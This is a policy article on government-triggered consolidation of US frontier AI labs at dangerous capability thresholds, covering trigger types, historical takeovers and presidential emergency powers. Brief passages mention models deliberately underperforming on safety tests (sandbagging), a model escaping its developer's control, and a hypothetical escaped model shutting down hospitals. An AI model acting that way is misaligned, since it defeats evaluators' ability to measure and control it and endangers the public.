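# Government-triggered consolidation of frontier AI at dangerous capability thresholds

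## What the plan is and why it waits

Late consolidation is a two-stage plan for governing advanced artificial intelligence. In the first stage, competing companies keep building more capable AI models. The second stage begins when the models reach a stated level of danger. The government then brings the leading companies' work under one direction by merging the companies, taking charge of the computing power they use, or taking ownership. The best-known early version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast in 2024 that the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) under government leadership once artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plainly near. AGI means AI that matches people at almost every kind of mental work.

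A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability, such as breaking into defended networks unaided, at which some action is due. A trigger is the finding or event that starts consolidation. A model may cross a threshold without triggering consolidation because nobody notices, and a frightened government may act even though no model has crossed one.

### The companies and what they hold

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability in existence. At the end of 2026, the frontier labs in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. On September 29, leaders of all five signed a voluntary accord at the White House on reviewing their own systems, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nvidia, which makes AI chips, signed too.

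Only OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the other two labs belong to much larger businesses. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) points out that the big technology companies have closely integrated their AI labs with the rest of their operations, so a government that wanted only the lab would have to separate it from a working firm.

Consolidation would have to bring together model weights, training methods, the staff who know those methods, and compute. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies the file that holds them has the model. The methods for training the next model are trade secrets, and much of that knowledge is in the heads of staff, who can resign. Cheng and Katzke include, as an extreme option, requiring key people to work for the government. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs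 models. It consists of chips, data centers and electricity, much of which the labs don't own. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in a foreign-affairs journal, notes that frontier AI relies on a handful of cloud companies for training and deployment. An order addressed to a lab may therefore not give the government control of the machines the lab uses.

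### Forms of consolidation

The lightest form of consolidation leaves every company in private hands. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A priority order under the act makes a company serve the government before its other customers. Giving such an order to a single lab would not consolidate the industry, since its rivals could carry on as before. Allocation, the act's power to decide who gets which materials, services and facilities, could go much further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could compel companies to accept contracts for its own project, then claim so much of the available compute that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. This plan rests on a literal reading of the act, and its feasibility is disputed, especially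 without approval from Congress or the courts.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the state and the companies, led by the United States and shared with its allies. Frontier training would happen at one cluster of chips, with several decision-makers in charge. The government could instead force the labs to merge into a single enterprise on its terms, perhaps still with private investors. Or it could pick one national company and steer contracts, chips and electricity to it until the other labs sell their businesses or fall behind.

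Government ownership is separate from consolidation. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His administration already held a stake in the chipmaker Intel. But if the government owned a tenth of each of three rival labs, they would still be separate competitors. Cheng and Katzke argue more generally that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control.

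Nationalization, the most extreme option, transfers a company or its assets to state ownership, and the US Constitution requires just compensation. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes it for those two labs, though its trigger is financial rather than a dangerous model. Cheng and Katzke thought a takeover of Microsoft, Google or Meta, each then worth more than $1 trillion, was financially and logistically implausible. They expected soft nationalization instead, in which the state gradually gains control through contracts, security rules, oversight and pressure. A reader of their essay replied that a government alarmed enough about superintelligence would resolve the legal and economic difficulties. Much of the disagreement depends on this point, because the obstacles are large for a government in its present mood,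 but late consolidation would happen when the government was more alarmed.

### Three kinds of trigger

Early AI rules mostly applied to models based on how much compute was used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. Their developers had to tell the government about planned training and share the results of safety tests. The order did not require any companies to merge, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but it is an example of a compute trigger. The main advantage of such a trigger is that a company can estimate the compute before training starts, so a government can act before the dangerous model exists.

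Such figures go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months the Chinese startup DeepSeek had built one of the best reasoning models of the day on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore leave the definition to an agency that can revise it. For their own testing schedules, labs have instead used "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that their testing intervals still differed, with OpenAI repeating its safety tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind at every sixfold rise.

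Measured capability comes closer to what people fear. The labs' published safety frameworks name abilities that oblige the company to add safeguards, inform the authorities or stop. Many of these definitions were loose when Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed them. Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model in its fourth safety level, though it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would require a response. By 2026, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding flaws in software. The Cairo Review treats that decision as an early version of a capability trigger.

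A test can prove that a model is able to break into networks, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, writes in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that nobody knows in general how to put an upper bound on what a model can do, and that both developers and the models themselves might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A test of the finished model may also come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that thieves could take the weights, or a model could escape its developer's control, during training or while only the company's own staff are using it.

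Using a harmful event as the trigger, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or biological incident, would avoid most of these measurement problems. The Cairo Review lists both kinds of event among the conditions that might lead to outright nationalization. Hardly anyone would still need persuading, but investigators would have to show that an AI model was responsible, and the harm would already have happened. A compute trigger gives the most time to act but the weakest evidence of danger, a harmful event gives the least time but the strongest evidence, and measured capability falls somewhere between.

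### The case for waiting and the case for acting

The case for waiting rests on the benefits of competition between labs. Cheng and Katzke say competition is arguably responsible for America's lead in AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that rival labs have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and to sell access widely, and that a single project would concentrate a great deal of power. If the danger never arrives, a country that merged its labs early will have given up these benefits and concentrated power unnecessarily.

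Uncertainty about the danger is a separate reason to wait. Winter and Bullock argue that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology, and that rules written too early tend to miss their target and are then hard to remove. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They want governments to put off binding decisions while spending heavily on the ability to make them well, through reporting duties, testing, whistleblower protection and expert staff. They also see merit in conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified trigger occurs, but they do not propose merging labs. They compare a government that starts a national AI project at the last minute to a student pulling an all-nighter before an exam, since recruiting experts and setting up secure channels takes years.

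One reason to act at a threshold is that labs are racing. A lab that pauses to investigate a warning sign may lose its place to one that does not. Society can tolerate that when the worst outcome is a faulty product, but much less easily when the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Another reason is the risk of theft, since releasing a model carefully does little good if someone else has its weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that labs may be unable to keep their weights from a determined foreign state without government help.

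The number of labs also affects the risk, apart from how well each behaves. Suppose five labs each hold a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of letting one happen in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or nearly 10 percent. One merged lab with the same 2 percent risk would cut the total by about four fifths. These figures are illustrative, and the reduction assumes that merging leaves the risk per lab unchanged. A merged project that raced against China or answered to nobody could easily be riskier than any of the labs it replaced. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team agrees that racing and theft are dangerous, yet calls a national project to build superintelligence extremely dangerous and favors a worldwide halt.

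Late consolidation tries to accommodate both the case for competition and the case for consolidation by applying them at different times. Competition brings most of its benefits below the threshold, where its failures are survivable, but above the threshold even a single failure may not be. On this view, competition is worth keeping for as long as it is safe, and the plan depends on consolidating before that changes.

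### Three tests

Two simpler policies avoid that problem. One is permanent competition. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, defends it and observes that every major technological revolution attracts calls for far-reaching political control. Under this policy nobody has to identify a moment of danger or hold a power to merge companies. The other is to take over now, as Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, urges on the ground that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. An immediate takeover needs legal authority and labs that still function afterward. But it requires no verdict on when a model has become too dangerous, and it gives the companies little time to prepare. Late consolidation works only if it passes three tests:

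1. Judgment: someone with the authority to act recognizes, correctly and in time, that the threshold has been crossed.
2. Law: the government has a power ready that reaches the weights, the staff and the compute, and that holds up in court.
3. Anticipation: the labs, knowing that a takeover may come, do not act in ways that defeat it.

The government has to judge whether AI has reached a dangerous threshold, and the labs hold most of the evidence. If it acts on a false alarm, it ends competition for no gain, and undoing a merger of this size would be slow at best. If it misses the threshold or recognizes it late, several labs will have dangerous models with no one in charge of them.

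The president may be able to keep AI labs in the US without being able to combine them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block a lab from moving money, equipment or weights out of the country by using export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers unusual threats from abroad. Neither step needs Congress, whereas nationalization does. Broader emergency powers would make it easier for the president to combine the labs, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave them out of their proposals because a government could use the same powers against companies that have done nothing wrong.

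Even a lab that cannot leave has other ways to respond. It can keep its test scores just under the threshold, release a model early so there is less to take over, or spend the years before the trigger lobbying against the law. It can also decide that it is better off joining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team lists possible inducements, such as payment, extra compute and help with security, and recommends working out the terms in advance because the consolidation could be rushed and chaotic.

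The tests a threshold must pass can conflict. A precise, published threshold gives officials something to measure and judges something to review, but it also shows every lab exactly how far it can go before the government steps in. A vague threshold is harder for labs to game but easier for them to challenge in court.

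## Radio, railroads and atomic energy, 1917 to 1946

Between 1917 and 1946 the federal government brought radio, the railroads and atomic energy each under single direction. Private companies had built radio and the railroads, and laws for taking them over were already in force when the United States entered the First World War. The government paid for most of the work on atomic energy itself, and Congress wrote the law afterward. The radio and railroad takeovers look more like late consolidation than the Manhattan Project does, although people who forecast a government-led AI effort usually compare it to that project, which built the atomic bomb.

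### Radio

The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or take over radio stations "in time of war or public peril or disaster". Congress declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the same day President Wilson's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) gave the Navy every station it needed for its own communications and allowed it to close the rest. The Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations and shut all the others, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). Amateurs had to certify that they had lowered their antennas and sealed their equipment.

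The Navy had wanted control of radio before the United States entered the war. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of a naval history by a retired captain, describes a bill of December 1916 that would have let the president take over stations in peacetime as well. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to go further and buy every commercial station within two years, arguing that the government had to hold them before any sign of hostilities. American Marconi, the main commercial operator and a subsidiary of a British company, led the opposition. The bill was still in committee when the United States entered the war.

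Daniels then used the war to make purchases that Congress had not approved. In May 1918 the Navy paid Federal Telegraph $1.6 million for its stations and patents. The company's representatives had warned that Marconi was trying to buy them, but nobody confirmed this, and the representatives were anxious to sell. The Navy also bought Marconi's coastal stations. The New York Herald (1918) reported that the two purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111. After the armistice, Daniels asked Congress to pass a bill making naval control permanent, and a congressman accused him of having taken over the commercial systems without its consent. The committee unanimously tabled the bill in January 1919, and Congress barred further purchases. The stations still in private ownership went back to their owners on March 1, 1920, almost three years after the Navy took them.

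The Navy held the stations but had no right to build new equipment, because several companies held patents on different parts of a working radio. After a court ruling in 1916, nobody could legally make the three-element vacuum tube unless both Marconi and its rival De Forest agreed. Contractors made such equipment for the Navy anyway, believing that patent owners could sue only the government. In March 1918 the Supreme Court held the contractors liable, and they threatened to stop production (Howeth, *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, 1963). Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Navy secretary, wrote to De Forest that month, accepting some of the liability on the government's behalf. In July Congress made the arrangement law, so the owner of a patent used in government work could sue only the United States, and only for money.

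Payment took years. After the war an interdepartmental board reviewed 1,400 contracts for equipment that had cost $40.4 million. Seven companies claimed a total of $14.9 million, and others filed claims without naming a sum. The board recommended paying $2.9 million in total, about 7 percent of the cost of the equipment, with the largest share going to American Marconi. Congress chose to leave the matter to the Court of Claims, which eventually settled nearly all the cases.

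The end of the war brought back the patent deadlock and the prospect of British control. General Electric owned the Alexanderson alternator, the best transmitter for sending signals across an ocean, and the Marconi companies offered more than $3 million for 24 of them and exclusive use of the design. In April 1919 two naval officers, Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper, persuaded General Electric's directors to break off the sale. According to *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963), General Electric had spent over $1 million on a machine that now had no buyer, and the officers suggested that the company start an American radio company to use the alternator. The two sides drafted a charter in which the Navy promised to urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly on long-distance radio. Daniels would not sign it without consulting Congress and his cabinet colleagues,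 and General Electric went ahead without him.

The company bought out the British shareholders, who feared that Congress might legislate against foreign control. In October 1919 it incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). American Marconi's shareholders exchanged their stock for RCA stock, and its whole staff moved to RCA. Foreigners could hold no more than 20 percent of the votes, and Bullard attended board meetings to present the government's views. AT&T joined in 1920 and Westinghouse in 1921, which put the most important radio patents in the hands of one group of companies, in which the government owned no stake.

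Of these cases, RCA most resembles a merger of AI labs under private ownership, and the government soon lost its influence over the company. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. By December 1920 Hooper was complaining that several people inside the company were determined to monopolize radio apparatus. Howeth blames former Marconi managers who brought their old policy with them, though as a Navy man he may be generous to the Navy. The officers had expected RCA to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers, but that expectation depended on a charter that Daniels never signed. A government that persuades AI labs to merge would likewise have to get its conditions in writing before they combine, because afterward it would be bargaining with one strong company instead of several weaker ones.

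### Railroads

In 1917 the American railroad system consisted of some 2,900 companies, and wartime traffic to the Atlantic ports had brought it close to collapse. A clause in the Army Appropriations Act of 1916 let the president take over transportation systems in time of war. President Wilson (1917) used it in response to the congestion, in a proclamation of December 26, almost nine months after the United States declared war.

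Wilson took over the railroads and their terminals, warehouses, sleeping cars and telegraph lines. He put William McAdoo, his Treasury secretary and son-in-law, in charge. Company boards and employees kept running the trains in their companies' names, but McAdoo's orders overrode those of every regulator. Financial History (2024) adds that McAdoo filled the supervisory posts with experienced railroad managers and told them to suspend their loyalty to their own companies.

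Wilson promised the owners compensation, and Congress settled the terms three months later. In the Federal Control Act, the U.S. Congress (1918) treated the takeover as a kind of rental and capped each company's yearly payment at its average operating income over the three years to June 30, 1917:

annual payment ≤ (I₁ + I₂ + I₃) / 3

Here I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the company's operating incomes in those three years. If they were $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, the company could receive up to $10 million a year. If its lines then earned $13 million under federal control, the government kept the extra $3 million. If they earned $6 million, the government had to pay the other $4 million. An owner who rejected the offer could draw up to 90 percent of the estimated amount while the dispute went to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. Congress also set up a $500 million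 fund for expenses and required the government to return each railroad in about the same condition as when it took over.

These terms moved the business risk from the owners to the taxpayer, which helps explain why the industry supported the takeover. Janson and Yoo add that the companies had long wanted a single body to coordinate them and restrain competition. McAdoo raised wages to prevent strikes, and the government raised rates by 28 percent, but the railroads still ran at a substantial deficit.

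Congress had required federal control to end within 21 months of the formal conclusion of peace and had declared that the act implied nothing about future ownership. Returning the railroads was still a political fight. McAdoo wanted five more years of federal control because he doubted that private owners would make the large investments the system needed, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. The unions were content with federal control, and the companies were in no hurry to end it. Shippers, who were paying the higher rates, wanted the old regulator back. The Senate passed a bill to merge the whole industry into one entity, but the House resisted.

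Wilson pressed both chambers by announcing that federal control would end on March 1, 1920, and Congress passed a compromise, the *Transportation Act of 1920* (1920). It gave the railroads back to their owners with a guaranteed return of 5.5 percent for two years. It also let them pool their business if the regulator approved, which left the industry less competitive than it had been before federal control.

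Something similar happened to the telephone system, which the government held for a year from July 31, 1918. Postmaster General Albert Burleson used his control to consolidate the competing telephone companies, and Janson and Yoo consider him a significant force behind the return of AT&T's monopoly. R Street finds more broadly that government protection repeatedly produced monopolies and stagnant markets over the last century of American communications policy. The wartime record partly supports this argument, because the loss of competition outlasted federal control, which ended within about three years in every case. However, the Navy also broke a patent deadlock that the radio companies had failed to resolve themselves, and the deadlock returned as soon as wartime protection ended.

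### Atomic energy

The government built the Manhattan Project from scratch in 1942 rather than taking over an existing company, as TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) points out. The legal monopoly came a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Congress had to decide who could work on atomic energy in peacetime. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members and directed the president to transfer to it all the government's existing atomic weapons, plants, patents and contracts.

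Congress separated private work from state work by what was in effect a capability threshold. Fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A private laboratory could own equipment for producing it only if the equipment was useful for research and could not, in the commission's opinion, produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission owned every larger plant. It also owned all the fissionable material in the country, whoever had made it, and could distribute it to researchers only in amounts too small for a weapon. If scientists found another material that could release large amounts of energy in the same way, the commission could add it to the list of fissionable materials without going back to Congress.

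The act also restricted information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Information was secret because of its subject, so the rule covered a private researcher's notebook as well as government files. Disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and it gave inventors 60 days to report any new invention useful for either purpose.

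The commission decided what compensation was just for the property and patents it took. An owner who disagreed received half of that amount at once and could sue for more. The commission had relatively little private property to buy, however, because the government had financed most of the work.

Congress included a way to reopen the field. Once a civilian use became practical, the commission had to report on it to the president, who would send the report to Congress. After 90 days, the commission could start issuing licenses. But it could not license a civilian activity that produced fissionable material as a byproduct. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so private nuclear power needed a new law. The NRC, which licenses American reactors today, describes the 1946 arrangement in its own history as a "virtual Government monopoly".

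Time reported that five teams, of two companies each, had studied nuclear power for the commission and that some of their findings were optimistic. The commission itself then recommended that private companies be free to own reactors. Congress agreed in 1954, but the government kept title to the fuel until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The government had given up the railroads after 26 months, but it took eight years to let private companies own reactors and 18 to let them own the fuel.

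### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

In all three cases the trigger was public. Congress declared war by a recorded vote, and Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. With AI, officials would have to persuade Congress and the courts with test results, many of them from the labs, before a model had done any visible damage.

They might also have to do it in peacetime, when Congress was much less willing to consolidate an industry. Daniels failed to win permanent control of radio both before the war and after it, and the Senate's plan for a single railroad enterprise also failed. Congress accepted only one peacetime consolidation, that of atomic energy, after the bombing of two cities had removed any doubt about the danger. The Radio Act of 1912 is a partial exception because it covered "public peril" as well as war, although Wilson relied on the war when he used it.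 Both wartime takeovers were also authorized by statutes that predated the emergency, whereas President Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

Weapons material is easier to measure than AI capability. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a bomb needs a minimum amount of it. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissionable material, since it is physical and a government could ration it. But a compute limit goes out of date as algorithms improve, and ordinary businesses use the same chips, while they had no use for plutonium. An AI agency with the commission's power to update its own definitions would have to use that power far more often.

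The atomic case gives little guidance on what to pay the owners of an AI lab, because private investors have financed most of the labs' work. The railroad formula is more relevant but would fit badly, because it based payment on the past income of mature companies. A young lab that spends more than it earns could have a three-year average income below zero, even though its investors had paid for the prospect of large future profits. In 1918 Congress let the president agree on a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average unfair. Most standalone AI labs would probably qualify for such an exception and end up disputing the amount in court.

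Data centers are somewhat like railroads, since they are large, fixed and easy to find. Wilson took the terminals and telegraph lines along with the tracks, and a takeover of AI labs would likewise have to extend to the cloud companies. Model weights differ because a government that seized them would not know whether it had the only copy. A lab would also be harder to return in good condition than a railroad. Routine maintenance might preserve a locomotive's value for two years, but a lab would lose much of its value if its models did not improve in that time.

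The radio patents are closer to what the labs own, because their value also lay in technical knowledge split among several companies. Patents are published, so the government only had to stop the owners from blocking the use of their inventions. But a contractor protected from lawsuits would still not know how a lab trains its models. The government would need a duty to disclose, like the one Congress imposed on atomic inventors in 1946. Secrecy would also be harder to impose. The 1946 rules extended secrecy that had surrounded the bomb project from the start, whereas AI researchers have published many of their basic methods and companies have already released powerful models.

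None of these takeovers depended on forcing engineers to work for the government. Most engineers kept their jobs, and the American Marconi staff who joined RCA noticed only "a different company name on the pay check", in a phrase Howeth quotes. A takeover of AI labs that left research teams and pay alone might also retain their staff. Those staff would probably keep their old habits and loyalties, as the Navy found RCA's managers did. Researchers who objected to working for the state could still resign.

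Janson and Yoo conclude from the telephone takeover that governments have trouble overseeing industries with fast-changing technology and high investment needs. Frontier AI has both features. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since the government directed difficult, fast-moving research and got its bomb within a few years. But the project was developing one weapon for one customer. A merged AI lab would inherit businesses and members of the public who use its models every day, and somebody would have to decide whether to keep serving them.

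## The 1952 steel seizure and presidential emergency powers

Unlike President Wilson in 1917, President Harry Truman relied on no statute when he seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled against him. A president who took over AI labs without relying on a statute would have to explain how the case differed from Truman's.

### Truman and the steel mills

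During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. A federal board recommended a settlement, but the companies refused its wage increases unless they could raise prices by more than the government would allow. The union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills and keep them running. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in the field, since almost every weapon contained steel.

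The seizure changed little at the mills. The company presidents became operating managers for the United States, the same managers ran the plants in the companies' names, and the companies could keep paying dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

Truman had passed over several legal routes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him ask a court to delay the strike, but Congress had enacted it over his veto, and he blamed the companies more than the union. Two other laws allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, which his administration admitted it had not met. It called the seizure procedure in one of these laws, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. The administration instead relied on the president's powers under the Constitution. When District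 Judge David Pine asked about the limits of those powers, the government's lawyer agreed that the Constitution had limited Congress and the courts but not the executive. Truman's supporters in Congress quickly distanced themselves from this argument. Pine ruled for the companies, but an appeals court suspended his order, and the government kept the mills while the case went to the Supreme Court.

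In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Congress could have authorized the seizure but had not, and in 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in emergencies. Black held that the Constitution did not authorize the seizure either, because the president's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to prevent a strike, and his duty to execute the laws did not include the power to make them.

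The six justices who voted against Truman did not all reject inherent emergency power. Tom Clark thought a president had some in a grave national emergency, and Harold Burton left the possibility open for more extreme cases. The three dissenters would have let Truman hold the mills until Congress could act. A president facing an AI emergency could therefore point out that five of the nine justices had not ruled out every seizure without a statute. But Clark voted against Truman because he had ignored procedures Congress had provided, and a president who bypassed today's seizure laws would have the same problem.

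Truman returned the steel mills after 55 days. If the government held an AI lab for that long, officials could copy its model weights and learn its training methods, and no court could undo what they had learned. Litigation can also take much longer. When President Trump imposed tariffs under an emergency law in 2025, lower courts ruled against him but paused their decisions, and the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A lab would need a court to block the seizure within days. The steel companies got an early ruling partly because the Supreme Court thought the damage from running a seized business would be hard to measure, and an AI lab could make that argument more strongly.

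### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them.

A president has the most power when Congress has authorized his action, expressly or by implication. A seizure of AI labs would belong in this first category if Congress had passed a law allowing it once a model crossed a stated threshold. The companies could still dispute whether the model had crossed the threshold and demand payment, but they would have great difficulty arguing that the president had no power to seize the labs.

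In the second category, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. Suppose an AI model escaped its developer's control and was shutting down hospitals, and the president sent officials to take over its servers for a week. If Congress had never addressed this situation, a judge might be very reluctant to order the servers returned during the attack.

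The president is weakest in the third category, where he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure here. Congress had already provided ways to seize plants that refused government orders, to condemn facilities, and to deal with disputes that threatened the whole economy, and Truman had used none of them. A takeover of AI labs would fall into the same category if Congress had set up a licensing system for dangerous models and the president seized the labs instead. The same might be true if Congress had considered a takeover power and voted it down, since Black counted the rejected amendment of 1947 against Truman. Supporters of late consolidation therefore risk weakening the president's claim if they force a vote they expect to lose.

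Which of Justice Jackson's categories would cover a takeover today is debatable. Congress has passed no law on seizing AI labs, which suggests the twilight zone. However, it has passed laws on seizing plants, and it let a broader requisition power lapse in 1953. The labs would argue that Congress had considered the seizure of private industry and chosen to keep only narrow powers. The government would answer that those laws concern military supplies and that their drafters were not thinking of a dangerous computer program. The labs' argument looks stronger than the government's against a lasting merger, but weaker against a seizure of a few days to contain an attack.

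Rivalry with China would not settle the question in the president's favor. Truman's lawyers had argued that sending troops to Korea gave him power to seize the means of supplying them. Jackson replied that the president is not "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". He also suspected that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", citing interwar Germany, whose governments suspended individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years. He preferred the system in wartime Britain, where Parliament had granted ministers their enormous powers and could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that somebody other than the executive must control emergency powers. A takeover law passed in advance, which Congress could end, would meet that condition, but it would not be met if a president seized the labs based only on his own finding that a model had crossed the threshold.

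### The emergency laws in force

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president declares an emergency. Any power he then has over companies comes from other laws, and he must name the ones he intends to use. He can renew the emergency every year. Congress can end it only by a joint resolution, which he can veto, so in practice opponents need two thirds of both houses. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of emergencies were still in effect, the oldest declared more than forty years earlier over the hostage crisis in Iran.

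In these emergencies, presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. He may then "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" many kinds of dealings in property, including its use and transfer. The power to direct and compel applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, though its wording otherwise seems broad enough to let the president run an AI lab.

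The act can apply to American companies. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the government's power to freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners could have an interest in money the charity held for their benefit. Frontier labs have foreign investors and customers, including the Japanese company SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. The president could plausibly restrict what SoftBank does with its shares, but a minority shareholder does not ordinarily own a company's computers or model weights. The government would need a much broader theory of foreign interest to take control of those. It would also have to show that the threat came from abroad, which would be easier if Chinese hackers were trying to steal the weights than if the threat were a dangerous model built in San Francisco.

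Even where IEEPA applies, it is better suited to stopping a business than running one. The government can freeze accounts and block transactions, and a lab that could not pay its staff or electricity bill would soon stop training models. That might contain a danger, but it would not combine the labs' work. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part. It also exempts information and informational materials. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a lab might argue that it covers some of what a model produces.

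*Learning Resources* makes an aggressive reading of the act harder to defend. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The majority treated each verb in the act as a distinct action for sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Merging two American companies resembles none of those actions. Three of the six justices in the majority also required clear wording from Congress for so large a power, even in an emergency.

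Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 succeeded the law that Wilson used on the radio stations, and it keeps the old phrase "public peril or disaster". In any national emergency he proclaims, the president may close radio stations or have a federal department use them. He can do the same with facilities for wire communication only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. His control then ends at most six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it earlier without his signature. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) presents section 706 as a sweeping power over wire and radio in a war or a national emergency, but the text is stricter about wires.

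Courts might not question the proclamation very closely. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points to *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, a 1919 case about the wartime takeover of the telephones, in which the Supreme Court treated possible abuse of this kind of discretion as something judges could not review. The center doubts how useful such old cases are for modern networks. The larger difficulty in applying the statute to AI labs is the meaning of "wire communication". A data center sends its answers to users over cables, so the president could probably cut those connections or take control of them in a war. But training a model is computing, and calling it communication strains the term. Computer chips also emit radio waves, but the radio clause covers only devices usable as navigational aids more than five miles away, because its drafters were worried about enemy aircraft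 and ships.

Under the section, the president also determines just compensation and asks Congress for the money. An owner who disputes the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. If the president certified $100 billion for the use of a network, for example, an owner who disagreed would receive $75 billion before suing. The penalties for disobedience are small by comparison. A company faces a fine of at most $5,000, unless it acted to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, although an individual can go to prison for a year. Congress has not substantively changed the section since 1951.

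### Laws for seizing plants

Two other laws let the president seize a factory, but he must first place an order for goods. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, which descends from a law that Truman chose not to use, does not require a war or an emergency. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*, lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces". If the company refuses the order, fails to give it priority or does not deliver, he may immediately take possession of the plant and operate it to produce what he ordered. A company officer who willfully refuses can go to prison for up to three years.

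For an order above $25 million, the president must first notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait through 60 days of continuous session. The law lets either house block the order by resolution during that time. The Supreme Court struck down such single-house vetoes in 1983, so the veto probably no longer binds the president, but he might still have to give notice and wait. An order for a custom frontier model would almost certainly cost more than $25 million. Two months is a long delay if the president is acting because a model has just become dangerous, and the lab would learn of the planned order from the notice.

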